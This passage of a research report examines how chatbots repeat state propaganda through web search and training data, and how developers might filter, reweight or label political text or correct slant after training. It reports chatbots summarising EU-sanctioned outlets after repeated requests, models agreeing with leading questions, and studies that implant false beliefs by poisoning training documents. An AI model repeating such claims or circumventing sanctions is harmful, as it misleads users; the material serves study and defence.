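| Repeating the claim in any way | 70% | 71% |
| Repeating it without flagging or contradicting it | 28% | 57% |
| Presenting it as true | 20% | 34% |

The two models look identical under the loosest rule and quite different under the others. Under the strictest rule, GDI's figures fall to about the level of NewsGuard's, even though GDI deliberately chose difficult questions. GDI's figures remain uncertain because it asked each model the Volnoye question eight times. If it did the same with every question, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions.

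Demos's result also depends on which answers are counted. In its study, 16.6% of answers treated the claims as legitimate or endorsed them, and another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. Counting both groups would give 47.5%. OpenAI objected that the study had used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral objected that the researchers had tested a raw model rather than its finished assistant.

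Counting citations can produce even higher numbers. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, measured how often chatbots cited "state-aligned" media when answering questions about global conflicts. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) gives the result as 57% of responses. FDD is concerned about Qatari and Turkish outlets as well as Russian and Chinese ones. An answer that cites one of these outlets to report a government's position may be accurate.

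### The language of the question

An audit in English can miss most of the problem for people who ask in Russian. In the NATO StratCom study, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent ten weeks asking four AI services about Latvia's October 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state more than eight times as often as answers in Latvian. Up to 80% of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers cited such sources.

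A similar study of Sweden's election, which Propastop also describes, found such sources in 20.9% of answers in Russian and 0.1% of those in Swedish. The rate was below 1% in Arabic and Somali, so chatbots' poor handling of minority languages does not fully explain the Russian figure. ISD found little difference between English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The problem seems specific to Russian, in which state outlets publish a great deal and other sources may not cover local Latvian topics.

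The services also differed widely in the Latvian study. On the same questions, Google's Gemini cited hostile-state sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI search in 20% and OpenAI's search service in 16.8%. Greene and Shapiro, by contrast, found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, but the two studies used different questions and lists of sources. The Latvian study also counted outlets that its researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives, including the most cited source, bb.lv, a Russian-language site in Latvia. When the researchers counted only sources owned by hostile states, the rate for Russian answers fell from 34.6% to 17.8%.

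### How many answers are affected

All of these rates apply to questions that someone chose because propaganda exists on the subject. Most people rarely ask such questions. As an illustration, suppose one question in 1,000 is of the kind NewsGuard tested, and that the chatbot fails on 33% of them:

0.001 × 0.33 = 0.00033, or 0.033% of all answers

That is 33 bad answers in every 100,000. The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, because the companies do not publish how often people ask about these subjects. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that they release aggregated figures. For someone who asks about Ukraine or minority rights in one question out of 20, the same calculation gives 1,650 bad answers in every 100,000, or 50 times as many. A low average can therefore hide a substantial problem for people who often ask about these subjects.

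Leaving out the base rate also makes propagandists look more successful than they are. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, has boasted that his sites "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence", according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). No audit measures anything like that figure. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

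The fair comparison for a chatbot is often a search engine. NPR ran the same 30 questions through four search engines and counted a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim. The search engines failed to challenge false claims more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries above search results. Propaganda reached people through search long before chatbots existed, and based on this evidence, a chatbot with web access reduces that exposure.

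### Grooming or data voids

Researchers disagree about why chatbots cite propaganda sites. NewsGuard attributes this to LLM grooming. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain most of what they saw. When reliable outlets have not covered a subject, a chatbot that searches for it finds whatever other sources have published.

Their main evidence is which questions led chatbots to cite Pravda sites. All 34 answers that cited one came from ten narrow questions, five adapted from NewsGuard and five written to match specific Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. None came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Microsoft's Copilot made nearly all the citations, and only four of the 34 answers used the link to support a false claim.

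Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. That would be true of an overwhelmingly successful campaign, but a weaker one would show up first in data voids, where planted pages have little competition. Their result therefore fits both explanations. The study also included only three broad questions.

The explanations overlap. GDI describes data voids as blind spots that adversaries can create as well as exploit. For example, someone who falsely reports the capture of a town creates a subject that only their own side has covered. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids but doubt that the Pravda network does, because it copies and translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. This is a good argument about the network's methods, but it makes no difference to a user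 whether a page they find in a void was put there on purpose.

The dispute is easier to settle for the Pravda network alone. Its sites made up only 1% of the citations of hostile-state sources in the Latvian study, and ISD found two links to them in 300 answers. Chatbots cited Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik and other openly official sources far more often. These results suggest that the network has had little direct success in reaching chatbots' answers through search, at least in the languages and on the subjects tested, though its claims may still spread through other sites.

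The two explanations point to different remedies. To counter grooming, a developer would block the planted sites. GDI tested this on Claude by blocking 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist, and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but blocking known sites did not solve the problem, perhaps because other pages carried the same claims.

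The remedy for data voids is more reliable material. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools are wrong more often where questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce. FDD attributes part of the scarcity to newspapers' paywalls and blocks on AI crawlers. But nobody can fill every void in advance, since newspapers do not publish articles to report that a town has not changed hands. In such cases the chatbot has to recognise that its sources all come from one side. Claude did so for Volnoye, explaining that every report it found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation.

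### Which evidence bears on training

Most of these audits cannot show whether Russian propaganda has changed what models learn, because the chatbots could search the web and many of the claims were newer than the models' training data. NPR and NewsGuard, for instance, tested chatbots in mid-July on claims that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. A high failure rate on such claims is evidence about search and how well a model judges its sources.

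A sudden change in the sources a model cites can also suggest that the cause is its search rather than its training. Shortly before the Latvian election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti. The researchers suggest that a change to its search or filtering caused this. That is more likely than retraining, although Anthropic could have released a new model at the same time.

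The Estonian test is more informative about training because the models could draw only on what they had learned. Its questions covered the status of Crimea, the history of NATO and the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, all of which had been written about extensively long before any model's training cutoff. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 95.2, and other Claude models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus also did well. Mistral's models were in the bottom third.

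There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, so a Claude model graded the Claude models that scored highest, though experts from Propastop had validated its grading. The test also doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. A model could score badly because it absorbed Russian narratives, because it knows little about the Baltic states, or because it tends to agree with the user. Comparing the neutral questions with the leading ones would help to distinguish the tendency to agree from the other two explanations. The Institute of the Estonian Language's public leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, links to the underlying data.

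The remaining evidence on training comes from outside these audits. Memorisation tests show that models can complete phrases from Chinese state media and recite some Russian state articles, and the experiment by Waight and colleagues shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers. Neither concerns the Pravda network, and no published test has yet shown that a commercial model learned a false claim from the network's pages.

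What a model has learned also affects how it handles the pages it fetches. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false claims. A model trained on an explanation of why a story is false can reject a page that repeats the story, even when the search returns no other page. Better training data can therefore reduce errors that begin with a search, as long as the claim, or one like it, predates the training cutoff.

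### Sanctioned Russian outlets

Some Russian media outlets are under EU sanctions that apply whether or not a particular article is true. The EU imposed the sanctions on RT and Sputnik in March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and has since added other outlets. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) explains that the sanctions make it illegal to host or broadcast the listed outlets' content to audiences in the EU, including on social media.

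In June and August 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested whether chatbots would bypass this ban. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that all three chatbots in its title summarised articles from sanctioned outlets on request, with links and word-for-word excerpts, but did not consistently mention the sanctions. Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused. Poukhli's *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that chatbots produced some of the summaries after opening pages stating that the outlet was under sanctions.

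RSF's test covers search rather than training, because the chatbots were fetching current news. Its users had asked for RT and Sputnik by name, so the test does not show that chatbots offer these outlets to people who want something else. It does show that the companies could block the outlets, since Meta did.

It is less clear how far the ban covers a chatbot's answer. Reproducing an RT article seems close to broadcasting it, but mentioning RT's version of an event to correct it is different. In 2025 ISD asked the European Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply when chatbots cite listed outlets. RSF now wants the EU to investigate whether OpenAI is meeting its obligations to prevent systemic disinformation risks, and to open infringement proceedings over the other chatbots.

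Even strict enforcement against chatbots would leave other routes to Kremlin-linked sites open. ISD found that most sanctioned Kremlin-linked websites remain accessible across Europe, according to UNITED24 Media's *Despite EU Sanctions, Kremlin Propaganda Remains Online Across Europe, Investigation Finds*. Espreso reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025, a small fraction of the traffic to the major Russian outlets.

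A list of banned domains also misses copies on other sites. In answer to questions in Italian, Spanish and German, ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes through a link to an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it. To catch such copies, a company would have to compare the text of a page with known RT articles, much as researchers trace scripted news through a training corpus. ISD recommends that companies either block state-attributed sources or label them clearly. Labels are still rare. In the Latvian study, only 5.4% of answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such.

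## Choosing which political text to keep in the training data

A developer who wants to change what a model learns in training has to change the corpus, and that choice is expensive to reverse once a large model has been trained. Developers already discard a great deal of text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data. Political text is harder to filter because people disagree much more about what to remove.

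A developer has seven main options and can combine them.

| Option | How it works | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outlets | Drop every page from listed sites | Loses the sites' ordinary reporting | The model still completes phrases from the blocked sites |
| Filter by words or classifier | Drop documents that software flags | Mistakes can fall mostly on one group or party | The remaining text leans further to one side or lacks some dialects |
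| Remove near-duplicates | Keep one copy of texts that largely overlap | Also removes widely printed agency news | Lightly edited copies of a script remain |
| Reduce the weight of sources | Use their documents less often in training | Somebody has to justify each weight | The slant stays, or turns into the opposite slant |
| Balance the sides | Set the weights so that each side has an equal share | Repeats scarce text and treats every dispute as even | The model recites the repeated text or presents settled facts as open |
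| Attach source labels | Put the web address at the top of each document | Works best if the user's question also carries a label | The answer is the same whatever the label |
| Add reliable text | Write, license or translate it | Money, and a decision about what is reliable | Answers on the subject do not improve |

### Blocking outlets and removing copies

Blocking websites requires only a list of web addresses, and the rules that Graf and colleagues tested already include such lists. But a list misses text reprinted on other sites, which made up almost nine-tenths of the Chinese state-coordinated documents that Waight's team traced. Blocking can also remove a large share of the text in languages that have little to begin with. In one large corpus, for example, state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages.

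For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), researchers removed one category of sources at a time from the Pile, retrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on 27 sets of questions. Removing Common Crawl (27% of the data) lowered average performance by 4.8%. Removing books (7%) lowered it by 2.7%, while removing academic papers (13%) made almost no difference. The variety of the text removed mattered more than the amount. Blocking a few hundred propaganda sites would remove much less text, so it would probably do little harm to a model's general abilities, but it could leave the model ignorant of places where those sites publish most of the news.

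Removing near-duplicates deals with some of the reprints. A common method splits each document into short runs of words and calculates

overlap = runs that both documents contain / distinct runs in the two together

The developer deletes one of the documents if the overlap exceeds a threshold, often about 0.8. Suppose two newspapers edit the same government script, and each article has 300 runs, 200 of them shared. The overlap is 200/400 = 0.5, so both articles stay. The measure that Waight's team used to trace scripts gives 200/300 = 0.67, above their threshold of 0.2. Ordinary deduplication can therefore miss copies that a search for scripts would find. A lower threshold would catch them, but would also delete independent newspapers' edited versions of agency stories.

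Removing copies is still worthwhile, because copies of a believable story can have much of the effect of new articles. *Believe It or Not* held the amount of training constant and varied the number of different documents. A much smaller set, repeated many times, implanted plausible false claims about as well as 40,000 different documents did. For one implausible claim, cutting the set to 2,000 documents lowered the belief rate from 80% to 50%.

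### Filtering by word list or classifier

The makers of C4 deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally written to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined 100,000 of the deleted documents. Only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics, including legislative debates on same-sex marriage.

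The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Software trained on tweets and census data estimated these dialect labels, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering with word lists. A list of propaganda terms would also remove legitimate text, because historians and reporters quote the slogans they write about.

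A classifier takes context into account, but it can make more mistakes with one party's text than with the other's. On American news articles, the classifier that Ceron and colleagues used found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Suppose a developer used it to delete partisan articles from a perfectly balanced set of 1,000 on each side:

left-leaning articles remaining: 1,000 − 590 = 410

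right-leaning articles remaining: 1,000 − 750 = 250

The filter would turn a balanced set into one with 1.6 times as many left-leaning articles as right-leaning ones. Developers should therefore measure a filter's error rates separately for each side, and publish them.

Deleting only the unwanted passages wastes less text than deleting whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two methods by removing medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they hid medical passages, the largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. For the same reduction in medical ability, removing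 passages also did less damage to the models' ability in biology, a neighbouring subject. A similar filter could remove a propagandist's quotation from a news report and keep the rest. But it would need reliable labels for propaganda passages, and even professional annotators often disagree on them.

### Removing knowledge and removing a slant

The best evidence for filtering concerns biology rather than politics. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document flagged for containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the last part of training and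 kept those it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the removed subject and caused no measured loss elsewhere. This effect also held up against 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge, more than ten times as much as protections added only in post-training could withstand.

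A slant is probably harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which removing toxic text did not make models reliably safer. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, can develop without any particular fact. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the finding by Hu's team that deleting half of the hostile sentences from partisan tweets barely helped. A false story about one laboratory resembles the knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*, and a developer might well be able to remove it, but warmth towards a government can come from thousands of articles that share no single claim.

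Filtering also offers little protection during live web search. The filtered models could still use the biology removed from their training data when it appeared in the prompt. A model that never learned a propaganda story could likewise repeat it from a fetched page, and might be less able to recognise it as propaganda.

### A reweighting example

Instead of deleting text, a developer can change how often training uses it. If group k has n_k documents, each with weight w_k, then

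group's share of training = w_k n_k / Σ w_j n_j

where the sum covers all groups. The Dolma 3 sample contained 18,196 documents labelled left, 10,260 labelled right and 445,381 labelled neutral. To give the two sides equal shares, the developer can leave the other weights at 1 and set

weight of left-leaning documents = 10,260 / 18,196 ≈ 0.56

Each side then counts as 10,260 documents. The cost is equivalent to losing about 7,900 documents, or 1.7% of the sample.

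Raising the weight of the smaller side keeps all the text but repeats some of it. In Dolma 3, the right-leaning documents would need a weight of 1.77. In Olmo 3's example answers, which include 3,289 left-leaning documents and 523 right-leaning ones, each right-leaning document would have to appear about six times. The model might then memorise those documents instead of learning the range of views on the right.

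The weights also depend on the classifier's labels, which may be wrong. The table applies the 0.56 weight under two kinds of labeling error that the published tests cannot rule out. In both cases, the classifier also misses 19% of left-leaning documents and 11% of right-leaning ones, and these keep their full weight.

| Neutral documents wrongly labelled | True left-to-right ratio before | Ratio after reweighting |
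|---|---|---|
| 1% as left and 1% as right | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 2% as left and none as right | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In the second case, the corpus started out balanced, and the correction left it with over 1.5 times as much right-leaning as left-leaning text. A developer should have people check a sample of the labels before acting on them.

Even correct labels would not balance each subject, because left-leaning and right-leaning documents cover partly different topics.

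The evidence that reweighting would change a model's politics is indirect. Ceron and colleagues found similar political stances in the four pretraining corpora they studied, and conclude that ordinary differences in curation may have little effect on a corpus's overall politics. Deliberate reweighting is a stronger intervention, and a developer could test its effect by training two small models on the same documents with different weights.

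### Labels for sources and for false claims

Developers can keep political text and label it with its source. A model can then learn that a phrase is common on a ministry's site and rare elsewhere. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address before its text, then finished training on unlabelled text so that the model would also work without addresses. Afterwards, adding a suitable address to a prompt could steer the model's answer. A test that replaced the addresses with meaningless codes showed that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source, so the model did not need to recognise a site's name to benefit.

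Address labels can also make training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can make a model worse at working out the context when a prompt gives few clues, as many users' questions do.

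None of this shows that a model will distrust a propaganda outlet. Labelling news articles by source brought only modest gains even on a simpler task. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained models on articles labelled by address, country and continent, then tested them on questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which agency publishes the census. When the prompt gave the country, the larger model trained with labels changed its answer correctly between two countries in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for a model trained without labels.

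In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns more from sources that have been reliable. They put one random tag on statements that agreed with the rest of the training data and another on statements that did not. When the model later trained on new statements, it absorbed more from those with the reliable tag. The difference was small but grew with the size of the model, and the model still absorbed some of the unreliable statements. Propaganda is a harder case because an outlet that mixes true and false reports gives a weaker signal of reliability, and its articles carry a different source label when another site reprints them.

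Signs of authority inside a document seem to have little effect on whether a model believes its claims. In *Believe It or Not*, the researchers rewrote false documents to cite respected institutions, invented ones or none, and the model believed the claims about equally. Telling the model after training that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense reduced its belief only slightly. Marking a document as fiction does not reliably help either, because a model can learn the story's claims without learning that they are fictional. A developer who adds "this is Russian disinformation" above an article should therefore test whether the model has learned the warning along with the article's claims.

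Toxicity labels have had mixed results. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several methods. One labeled each training passage as toxic or non-toxic and then prompted the model with the non-toxic label. This cut the toxicity score from 41 to 19 on one test but only from 31 to 30 on another.

Models can also fail to act on a warning they receive while answering. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the unreliable source still influenced 29% of GPT-4o's summaries and 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason not to rely on labels instead of better text.

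### Adding reliable text

Adding text has the most effect on subjects that little has been written about. In the earlier example of a village election, planted passages made up 83% of the text on the subject. Another 1,000 honest passages would lower that share to 19%. The same number would not noticeably change the mix of text about a war that a million articles already cover.

Good coverage of a subject should make false claims about it less probable to a model, and so harder to implant. *Believe It or Not* provides some indirect support for this. The more probable a false claim was to the model before training, the more easily training implanted it, and this initial probability explained about 60% of the variation on most tests. The experiment did not test this with political text.

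The extra passages should come from people who gathered the facts independently. A thousand machine-written versions of one report would repeat its mistakes as often as its facts, and a local journalist may know things that aren't in any translated foreign newspaper.

### Reasons to keep propaganda

If a developer removes all propaganda from the training data, the model may fail at some useful tasks without becoming any more truthful. A student who asks how Soviet newspapers explained the Katyn massacre needs an answer that gives both the false Soviet account, which blamed Germany, and the evidence against it. Historians need the original wording, and moderators need a tool that recognises old slogans when people reuse them.

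Experiments on toxic text support this concern. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, the models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. Models identified it best when a reversed filter had removed the least toxic documents from their training data.

Li, Chen and colleagues found that training on toxic text could also make a model easier to correct. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of 4chan text. The table compares training on clean data with training on a mix containing 10% 4chan text. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

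| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Training on 4chan text improved the treated models, though it made the untreated model worse. The treated models probably improved because training on this text gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which the researchers could then suppress. The gain was tiny with ordinary example answers, and in most tests it shrank or levelled off when the share of 4chan text rose much above 10%.

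It is uncertain whether political slant behaves the same way, because toxic language is fairly easy to distinguish from polite language, whereas a scripted report can read exactly like news. Rathi and Radford also found that models could learn to refuse medical questions after medical passages were removed from their training data, so a model does not always need the removed text to respond sensibly. But those models struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another. A model trained without political text might similarly recognise a political question but be unable to tell propaganda from reporting. Keeping some propaganda, alongside good accounts of who made it and why, seems safer than removing it all.

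### The trouble with equal shares

Keeping equal amounts of text from each side of a dispute can make a model less accurate when the sides are not equally accurate. In 2022 a Dutch court found that a Russian-made missile, fired from separatist-held territory, had shot down flight MH17 over Ukraine. Russian state media have promoted several other explanations. If half of a corpus's passages on the crash contradicted the court's finding, pretraining would push the model towards giving that finding a probability of one-half.

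To give each side an equal share of the text, a developer also has to decide which sides to include. If every party gets the same amount, one with 1% of the vote counts as much as one with 40%, and violent movements could be entitled to a share too. If shares are proportional to votes, the developer has to change the corpus after each election and choose which country's elections count. Dividing the text into left and right avoids these problems but leaves out anyone who fits neither.

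Balance makes more sense for questions of value, such as how much tax the rich should pay, than for questions of fact. Even on questions of value, a developer can aim to include the best arguments for each widely held position without giving each the same number of pages. Many disputes involve both, so people with different politics should help to separate the questions of fact from the questions of value.

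### Who may decide

In most countries the developer decides, usually without explaining the choice. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful text, but none gave precise details of what it had removed or how much. The EU and China have both made rules about training data, with very different aims. (US federal rules on political neutrality concern a model's answers.)

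Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, a developer names its main public datasets and lists the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. The developer also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content. The template does not require political balance or the removal of lawful propaganda.

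A summary of a model's training data could show that a state broadcaster's site was a large source, but it would not show how much weight the developer gave that site or whether its articles were also collected from other sites. A developer that took its web pages from Common Crawl can name that archive without listing the outlets in it.

China regulates what training data may contain. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Developers must use lawful sources and work to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, and the services' output must uphold "core socialist values". Under GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect in November 2025, developers should check a source before collecting data from it, and should not use it if more than 5% of its content is illegal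 or harmful. Such content includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and material that damages the country's image. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators rely on such requirements when they review services before release.

The free-speech objection to the Chinese rules is that the government decides which political views a model may learn from. The rules can also exclude whole sources. If a reviewer judges that one article in 15 in a foreign newspaper damages China's image, under the rules the developer should leave out the other 14 as well. Vague categories give companies a reason to remove even more, to be safe. State-scripted news passes review easily, so it makes up a larger share of what remains. This may also affect people outside China, many of whom use Chinese models.

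The objection to the EU rule is weaker because the rule bans no text. Still, choosing sources is partly an editorial decision, and some people object to any law that forces a company to reveal such decisions. A public list also makes it easier for politicians and campaigners to attack particular sources. A company might drop a lawful but unpopular outlet to avoid a dispute, which would narrow the range of views in the corpus without any official asking for it. But keeping the list secret would not remove that pressure, because a government or an advertiser can also press a company in private, where the public cannot object.

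## Correcting slant after pretraining

Most companies that offer a chatbot did not choose the underlying model's training corpus and cannot retrain the model from scratch. They can still change the chatbot's answers by training the model further or by writing instructions that it processes before each conversation. Both methods are much cheaper than filtering a corpus, but they can add a slant as easily as remove one.

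### How post-training changes political answers

Training on example answers uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on questions paired with those answers. If the example answers to "Should taxes rise?" give arguments on both sides, the model learns to answer other disputed questions that way too.

The examples can also be slanted themselves. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's examples leaned left much more strongly than its pretraining data. Examples that express no political opinion can still introduce a slant, for instance by declining to criticise one religion while criticising another. Choosing examples for accuracy may not prevent this. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Suyash Fulay and colleagues in which training for truthfulness produced a lean to the left.

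Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, one of which a rater preferred. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the loss for each pair is

−log σ(β × (g_preferred − g_rejected))

Here g is how much training has raised an answer's log probability, σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The formula has no term for balance, so the model learns whatever the raters liked.

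It can also exaggerate their preferences. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a progressive or a conservative answer, and 60% of raters prefer the progressive one. The loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the progressive answer by

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, a common setting, this is about 58, so the model would choose the progressive answer of the two 98% of the time. Pretraining on a 60–40 mix of the same answers would move that figure toward 60%. Developers usually stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum, so the real shift is smaller, but a mild lean among raters can still produce a strong lean in the model.

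The effect of training on ranked pairs depends on what the pairs compare. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options during the training of Olmo 3.1 32B. The preference barely changed when the model trained on example answers, then rose sharply when it trained on pairs that ranked an assistant's conduct. A sister model went through the same stages with pairs that ranked the quality of reasoning, and it never acquired the preference. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model's score for social stereotypes stayed between 0.59 and 0.60 throughout post-training. Neither study tested politics, but they suggest that post-training does not correct a slant unless the developer targets it.

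System instructions change the model's predictions without changing its parameters, and a company can add or remove them in minutes.

### Consistency training

Phan's team, mostly researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tried to correct unequal treatment of the two sides. For example, when the team asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms. When asked to attack Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique that distinguished the religion from extremists. Either answer might be defensible alone, and the problem appears only when the two are compared.

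The team sorted 38 such techniques into seven kinds:

| Kind of unequal treatment | Example |
|---|---|
| Selecting information | One policy's costs appear, but only the other's benefits |
| Framing and emphasis | One party's scandal gets three paragraphs and the other's gets a clause |
| Wording | One politician "notes" a fact and an opponent "claims" it |
| Agency and cause | One leader's failure is personal, and the other's is due to circumstances |
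| Sources | One side has "respected analysts" and the other "partisan bloggers" |
| Deflection | Criticism of one side meets a reminder of the other's faults |
| Standards of evidence | One side's claims need proof and the other's do not |

To measure the problem, the team wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts about 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. A judge model compared the rhetoric of the two answers in each pair to produce a "sentiment consistency" score. It also graded each answer's helpfulness and averaged the grades into a "helpfulness consistency" score.

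The second name is misleading because that score does not compare the two sides. If the three possible grades count as 0%, 50% and 100%, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, the same as a model that partly helps both.

The training had five steps:

1. The team took about 1,000 entries from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, and a language model selected roughly 500 with a clear left–right divide.
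2. A model turned these into 500 one-sided requests, asking how good or how bad a left-wing or right-wing position is.
3. The team also wrote 500 open requests of the form "Tell me about" a topic. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an answer with a subtle left-wing spin and another with a right-wing spin.
4. Qwen3-14B, the model under correction, answered the requests and Gemini scored the answers. One-sided requests earned between −4 points for a refusal and +2 for direct, thoughtful help. For open requests, Gemini judged where the answer lay between the two spun versions and how useful it was.
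5. Reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

For open requests, the reward multiplies points for balance by points for usefulness:

| Answer | Balance × usefulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced and useful | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and useful | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 × 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and useful | 1 × 3 | 3 |

A slightly slanted but useful answer earns more than an evasive one, so the model cannot get a high reward just by hedging.

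### Results and costs

GPT-5.5 judged the results, so that the judge used in training did not also mark the final test.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with instructions to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |

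The trained model also had the highest average score under three other judges. The comparison with commercial models somewhat favors it, because two of the five test wordings begin "Tell me how good", which closely matches the training prompts. But it also improved on wordings it had not trained on, and its even-handedness on Anthropic's separate set of mirrored prompts rose from 82% to 98%, so the improvement is real. At 61.5%, though, the judge still found unequal rhetoric in many pairs.

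The last two rows show a drawback of relying on instructions. Anthropic's public system prompt made Claude's rhetoric more balanced but its answers less helpful, and the average of the two scores hardly changed.

Consistency training also has drawbacks. After training, the model refused none of Anthropic's political requests, down from 4%, and it more readily wrote one-sided arguments for either side. A company that wants to limit all political persuasion might consider this a step backwards.

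The method also defines balance as the midpoint between two answers that another model has slanted in opposite directions. If Gemini's left-wing version is stronger than its right-wing one, the midpoint moves left. Phan and colleagues checked for this by having a model rate how suitable each pair was, and 97.6% of Gemini's pairs passed, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. But no people wrote or labelled any of the pairs.

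Factual questions are a bigger problem, because the midpoint between a true account and a false one is partly false. The team lists false balance as a form of manipulation and expects the training to leave consensus positions unchanged, but its main tests do not measure factual accuracy or general abilities such as mathematics and coding.

Some of the test pairs are poor counterparts. For instance, "systemic racism" is paired with "rugged individualism", but the first is a claim about society and the second is an ideal, so a fair writer might well treat them differently. The topics are also mainly American. Every test uses a single question, so the tests would not detect a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

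### What remains inside the model

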